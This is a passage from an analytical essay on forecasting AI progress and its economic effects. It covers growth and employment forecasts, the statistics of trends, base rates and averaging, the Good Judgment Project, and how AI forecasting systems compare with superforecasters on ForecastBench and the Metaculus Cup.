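which would have removed about half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from growth, since revenue rose to almost 4.8 times its starting level within the year. This calculation assumes that people took $4.7 billion as the year-end figure. If they knew it was from August, they had allowed 16 months for the same increase and had underestimated growth by more.

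Some forecasts were still too low after a year of surprising growth. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* gives over $40 billion for OpenAI in August and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion at the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

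But the AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did. People who expect a technology to matter a great deal may overestimate how much others think about it.

Using AI companies' revenue to measure AI's effect on the economy would be another substitution. US output is around $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue equals about 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Customers may gain much more than they pay, or they may pay for tools that save them no time.

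### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others since generative AI came into wide use. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap for this age group at 19%.

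Other studies that Karger and colleagues review make the cause less certain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. Another study shows that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. If AI had simply made these workers less useful, we would expect their pay to fall too. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

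Employment can fall among young workers while total employment stays stable. If 10% of a profession's workers are juniors and their number falls by 19%, total employment falls by only 1.9%, which growth in a good year could easily offset. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the experts on the LEAP panel expect junior hiring at leading technology firms to stay low, and some name AI as a reason. If firms stop training juniors, they may also run short of experienced staff ten years later, as would have happened in radiology if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice.

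### Why the growth forecasts hardly move

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They forecast growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years before each date.

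| Group | 2030, all considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all considered | 2050, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists were also cautious about work. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 62% today. But they expected 59.2% if progress is slow, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, so the two scenarios differ by only about four points. Most of the decline in the slow scenario presumably comes from an ageing population.

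These economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance and still expected growth to stay close to its recent rate, so they were not judging AI's abilities in place of its effects. According to a calculation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts comes from differences between the scenarios. The rest comes from differences among people imagining equally capable AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what such AI would do to the economy, though some of the variation must also reflect recessions and other events unrelated to AI.

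Anchoring is one possible reason for the small effects. The researchers showed participants historical data, including growth of 2.4% in 2025, and every group's median forecast for 2030 is within 0.1 points of that figure. Few members of the public could have worked out a growth rate for themselves, so their agreement with economists to within a tenth of a point is probably due in large part to the figure they were shown.

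The economists have a better defence, since they cited past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. Electricity, computers and the internet all spread through the economy without permanently raising American growth, so predicting a lasting acceleration would have been wrong each time. A forecast of 2.5% is also higher than the 1.7% or so that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect in the long run. Over 25 years, that difference would make the economy about 22% larger.

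Their own answers suggest where the extra growth comes from. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. For their forecasts for 2050 to be consistent, growth in the other two scenarios has to average roughly

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) ÷ 0.86 = 2.3%

(This is approximate, because medians don't combine exactly as averages do.) So they expect growth well above the official 1.7% even without rapid progress. The medians can't show whether they think moderately capable AI will roughly make up for an ageing population, or whether they started from 2.4% and adjusted too little for ageing.

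Economists who calculate the effect task by task also get very different answers. Daron Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of work exposed to AI by the share of it that firms could profitably automate within ten years and by the saving in costs. With roughly his figures, the gain in productivity is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.7%

over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Doubling each of the three numbers makes the result eight times as large, about 0.55 points a year. That is within the range of 0.5 to 1.3 that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated from different assumptions about adoption and profitable tasks. The low estimate is therefore only as reliable as a few uncertain inputs. Acemoglu was also estimating what AI would do in the near term, which says little about an economy with the machines of the rapid scenario.

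Past growth is a much weaker guide to that scenario, because no earlier economy had machines that outdid people at most tasks. Some theoretical models imply explosive growth if AI can automate both production and research. But parts of the economy that AI can't speed up would hold back the rest. For example, an economy might have 100 workers, half making goods and half providing care, and people who always want equal amounts of both. If AI made the goods workers ten times as productive and did nothing for care, workers would move from goods to care, and output of each would rise from 50 units to about 91, an increase of 82%. Spread over twenty years, that would add 3 percentage points a year to growth.

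With such a bottleneck, adding those 3 points to recent growth gives roughly the AI experts' 5.3%. The economists' 3.5% would require a tighter bottleneck. But in the rapid scenario, robots can assist in any home or factory, so care might speed up too. An economist who still expects 3.5% in that scenario needs to explain what would hold growth back. Slow adoption is a good explanation for 2030 but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to buy the machines.

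## When simple rules work, and what corrects the errors

The economists who forecast growth of 2.5% followed a simple rule: expect roughly what happened before. They knew much more about AI and the economy, but little of it changed their forecast. Leaving information out can be a mistake, but it can also improve a forecast when data is scarce, because the forecaster can't tell which details matter and which are coincidences.

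Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain this with a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If many forecasters use the same method on different samples of past data, bias is the gap between their average forecast and the truth. Variance measures how widely their forecasts scatter around that average because of chance features of their samples. Noise is what nobody could have predicted. Bias in this sense is a property of a method, and a sensible person may accept some of it. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but it also fits the chance features, so its variance is high. When data are scarce, variance is likely to be the largest part of the error.

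To demonstrate this, Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place where the temperature follows a cubic curve over the year. They took samples of 30 noisy readings and fitted curves of different complexity. A quadratic curve is biased because it can't match a cubic one, but it predicted new temperatures better than a tenth-degree curve, which can match it exactly. They also report a 1999 study by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein that compared two methods on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates. Tallying counts the cues for and against and gives each the same weight, while multiple regression calculates the best weight for every cue. Regression fitted the known cases better, but tallying was better at predicting new ones.

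Tallying tends to succeed when the cues overlap, when they explain no more than half of the variation, and when there are ten or fewer cases per cue. AI forecasters often have few cases. For example, someone who tries to explain the time horizons of 15 leading models by computing power, training data and spending has five cases per cue. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best, a rule that decides by a single good cue, did worse than a more elaborate version of itself. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, claim only that complex machine-learning methods do not always forecast better than simple ones.

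### Extending the recent trend

Anyone who extends a trend has to decide how far back to start it. Suppose developers release a new AI accountant every three months, and each measurement of the longest job a model can finish is off by about half a doubling. A line through the last five models, which cover one year, estimates the growth rate with a standard error of about 0.63 doublings a year. A line through the last 17, which cover four years, reduces that to about 0.1. But if the growth rate changed during the first three of those years, the four-year line gives a biased estimate of the current rate.

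| Current pace compared with the four-year line | Squared error, one-year line | Squared error, four-year line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 doublings a year faster | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 1 doubling a year faster | 0.40 | 1.01 |

A line fitted to the longer period is better unless the pace has changed by more than about 0.6 doublings a year. The doubling time of METR's horizons fell from seven months to four, a change of 1.3 doublings a year. With these invented measurement errors, forecasters in spring 2026 should therefore have used the recent trend. It had held for about two years by then, and a line fitted to two years of data has a variance of only 0.07.

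Trends have recently predicted AI progress well. In October, Todd thought AI was on track for the 6-hour horizon implied by doubling every four months. Trends also gave a good idea of when AI would become good at forecasting. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Metaculus (2026) projected from its own data in February that AI would outperform the site's community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The April date was too early for general-purpose models, which were still approaching the community's level in May, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But that error of a few months is small compared with the gap of about ten years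 between Silver's and Cowen's estimates.

The rule fails when a curve bends or nears a ceiling, as it did for forecasters who predicted scores that were too high on MATH in 2023 and on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The forecaster also has to choose which quantity to extend, and extending percentage points, log-odds or task lengths can give different forecasts from the same tests.

### Using the record of comparable cases

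Base rates have so far worked better for forecasting AI's effects on society than its abilities. Spreadsheets did not eliminate accountants, and ten years of image-reading AI did not eliminate radiologists. But base rates did badly on mathematics. People had solved one Millennium Prize Problem in 26 years, or about 4% a year and 2% for half a year. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one by the end of the year, according to Astral Codex Ten. That was already more than double the base rate, and OpenAI announced a proof in September.

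A different comparison class would have suggested a much higher figure. People have set AI several hard mathematical tests since 2021, including MATH, the Olympiad and FrontierMath, and AI went from poor results to excellent ones on each within five years. But people who design tests for AI usually aim just beyond what current systems can do, so tests in this class tend to be solved early. The Millennium problems were not chosen to be just beyond AI's reach. A forecaster has to decide, without a formula, whether a famous unsolved problem is more like other famous unsolved problems or more like a hard test for AI.

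### Averaging several forecasts

Averaging forecasts helps when they fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose one person thinks that AI will do accountants' work by 2035 and another says 2055. If the true date is 2040, they miss by 5 and 15 years, or 10 on average, but the average of their forecasts, 2045, misses by only 5. If the true date is 2030, both forecasts are too late. They miss by 5 and 25 years, or 15 on average, and the average of their forecasts also misses by 15.

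It also helps less when people make the same mistakes. If n forecasters have errors with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging 100 forecasts with independent errors reduces the error variance to 1% of a single forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance only to 50.5%, about the same as averaging two independent forecasts. Averaging does not reduce any bias that all the forecasters share.

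Averaging AI forecasts worked for FrontierMath in 2025, when the AI Digest survey's median forecast was almost exactly right. It failed on MATH in 2022 and for the LEAP experts on FrontierMath, because most forecasters guessed too low. Averaging also requires judgement about whose forecasts to include. For the Olympiad gold medal, the XPT's superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and its experts 8.6%. The average of the two is about 5.5%, which is more accurate than the superforecasters' figure but less accurate than the experts'.

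According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that the combined forecasts of twelve language models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people over a three-month tournament. But the models shared a bias toward high probabilities. Their average probability was above 50%, although only about half of the events happened.

### What the Good Judgment Project measured

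The best evidence on correcting forecasters' errors comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011. Five university groups competed. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. A typical question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

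IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. (IARPA added up the gaps for all possible outcomes, which doubles these figures for a yes-or-no question.)

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, attributes the project's accuracy to training people in probability, letting them work in teams, and tracking results so that the best could work together in elite teams. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Teams did about 10% better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence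 Analysis Research Finds*.

A 10% improvement is useful but modest. If a forecaster says 72% every time and is right 72% of the time, her average Brier score is about 0.20. To lower it by a tenth, she would need to say 76% every time and be right 76% of the time.

Tracking did more, although much of its effect comes from identifying good forecasters rather than improving them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over two years, so the best were not just lucky. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the same research group found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as well at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could at 60.

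Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, found that algorithms could also combine forecasts better than a simple average did. Such algorithms typically give more weight to people with good records and push the combined forecast further from 50%. Suppose five people start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that raises her forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Together their evidence justifies odds of (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%. If all five have read the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. AI forecasters mostly read the same announcements, so pushing their combined forecast further from 50% could easily make it overconfident. It would have moved the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad even lower.

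### Which corrections work on AI questions

None of these experiments was about AI. Even if training had reduced the superforecasters' Brier score on the Olympiad question by a tenth, their forecast would have risen only from 2.3% to about 7%. For most other recommended corrections, there is no good measurement of accuracy on AI questions.

| Correction | Evidence from other questions | Evidence from AI questions |
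| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability training | 6–11% better Brier scores | No direct test |
| Teamwork | About 10% better than individuals | No direct test |
| Weighted aggregation | Better than a simple average | No direct test |
| Breaking a question into parts | Estimated share of natural deaths rose from 58% to 73% (truth above 90%) | Small changes to Carlsmith's six steps gave 1.6% to 13% |
| Asking in two formats | Reveals framing effects | Gap of 17 years for HLMI; factor of 600,000 for AI extinction |
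| Doubling times, log or log-odds scales | Doubling times greatly reduced errors on compound growth | Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected this and another mistake |
| Writing down what would change one's mind | No direct test | No direct test |
| Keeping score | Identified superforecasters | Few long-run forecasts have come due |

Asking the same question in two formats can at least stop a forecaster from being too sure. If her answers differ, she should find out why or report a wider range. The scale correction has the best theoretical support, because it fixes a mistake in arithmetic, but one writer's improvement is weak evidence of how much it helps.

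*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments choose in advance what would make them reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Forecasters can do the same with probabilities. Suppose an accountant gives AI a 20% chance of doing most of her profession's work by 2035. She also thinks there is a 25% chance that a large insurer will cover an AI auditor next year, which would raise her forecast to 40%. To be coherent, she must lower it if no insurer does:

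(20% − 0.25 × 40%) ÷ 0.75 = 13%

People readily name the news that would impress them, but may forget that its absence should also change their forecast. Writing down both numbers makes this harder to forget, but may not make the forecast more accurate, since 40% could be the wrong response to the news.

Checking forecasts against outcomes is hardest in AGI forecasting, where people need it most. The same review lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses.

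### Why superforecasters underestimated AI

Superforecasters have more practice in these methods than anyone, yet in the XPT they gave the four AI results an average probability of about 10%, less than half the experts' figure. Their limited knowledge of AI probably explains part of that gap, but it can't explain all of the error, because the experts were also surprised. AI forecasting systems can draw on far more research about AI than any superforecaster has read, but according to Astral Codex Ten they have also underestimated its progress, which is another reason to doubt that lack of knowledge explains all of the error.

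Some researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute doubt that the misses since 2022 need explaining. They told Astral Codex Ten that AI abilities rise together, so the misses may amount to one large correlated surprise. A forecast of 10% can be reasonable even if the event happens. This is a good defence of the XPT forecasts, but it is weaker for forecasts made in 2025 and 2026. By then forecasters knew about the first surprise and could have allowed for more of the same, yet many of their forecasts were still too low.

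Others suggested to Astral Codex Ten that the superforecasters' usual method suits AI badly. They normally start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which in most fields beats reasoning from one big idea. In AI, people who believed that larger models trained with more computing power would keep improving have done better. But superforecasters don't always stay close to past figures, since they overestimated carbon capture by a factor of about thirty in the same tournament. They seem to have expected rapid growth in carbon capture but not in AI. A base rate drawn from earlier language tests, such as LAMBADA, would have pointed to rapid progress on MATH, so they more likely erred by choosing a poor comparison class and trend than by using base rates.

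### AI systems as forecasters

If people forecast AI badly, they might use AI systems to do it instead. Most forecasting systems consist of a language model and a program that makes it search for information, consider sub-questions and combine several estimates. These systems automatically apply many of the corrections above in minutes. FutureSearch's system consulted 212 sources and answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8, while a team of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

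ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means a result like this would be quite likely if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, but doesn't prove that they are.

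Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. All four scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute also says its own statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

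### Copying the market

Good Judgment also objects that some systems may be copying market prices. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price as a probability, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that repeating the price would score 70.9 on these questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly.

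A market price combines many people's opinions, so copying it is a form of the averaging rule. Here, copying beat most of the elaborate systems. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, but that comparison is harsher because it uses a price ten days newer than the one in the question. The superforecasters beat copying by 4.7 points and Cassi's system beat it by 5.7, so at least one AI system seems to have added something beyond the market price. However, for questions such as when AI will replace accountants, there may be no well-informed market to copy.

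### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of old human forecasts because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Until recently, people were ahead. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between Metaculus' professional forecasters and bots, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and the professionals led in all of them. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second and an AI system came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it in September, and other bots came second and fifth.

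The summer result is good evidence that the best systems can compete with skilled people on short questions, but weaker evidence that they are better. The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Either a bot's performance depends mostly on the underlying language models, or the ranking among good systems is largely due to chance.

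### Conditional and long-run questions

Governments often care more about what a policy would change than about what will happen anyway. One might ask, for example, how many accountants there will be in 2035 if the law lets AI sign company accounts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this about a year before Astral Codex Ten described its work, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

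Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what the law causes. Governments might pass such a law only where accountants are already scarce, in which case the law would not have caused the shortage. To test causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. Nobody can replay the labour market this way, so accurate forecasts in the game would be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that labour-market forecasts are right.

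Long-run forecasts are even harder to check. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to score them over several years. A forecaster at Mantic, which builds them, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over longer periods, though he has no rigorous test to support this.

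### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from human writing, so they could learn human biases too. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave models puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Larger models, up to GPT-3, gave the intuitive wrong answer more often, but the later ChatGPT models mostly got the puzzles right. They may have reasoned better, or they may have seen many such puzzles in training. Either way, a model that solves well-known puzzles can still show the same bias in its forecasts.

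Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that AI systems still sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning. A forecast about the common cold may be an example. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that infections would halve by 2040, reasoning that a chain of requirements in biology, funding, adoption and measurement all had to be met. Such reasoning can lead to the multiple-stage fallacy. But Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%, so 7% may be reasonable. All three could still be too low if they underrated the same easier route to halving infections.

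Copying a market price is often the right thing to do, even though it looks like anchoring. To tell whether a system anchors irrationally, researchers would have to show it uninformative numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel of fortune, and see whether its forecasts moved.

The most important error here is that AI systems underestimate AI. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to assume the views of people who expect very fast progress does not solve this. The system raises its probabilities for every question about AI, replacing the question of what fast progress would imply with the easier question of which answers sound like fast progress. If AI could do most accounting tasks by 2030, for example, the chance that firms stop hiring trainees should rise, but so should the chance that governments restrict AI audits, which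 would slow the change.
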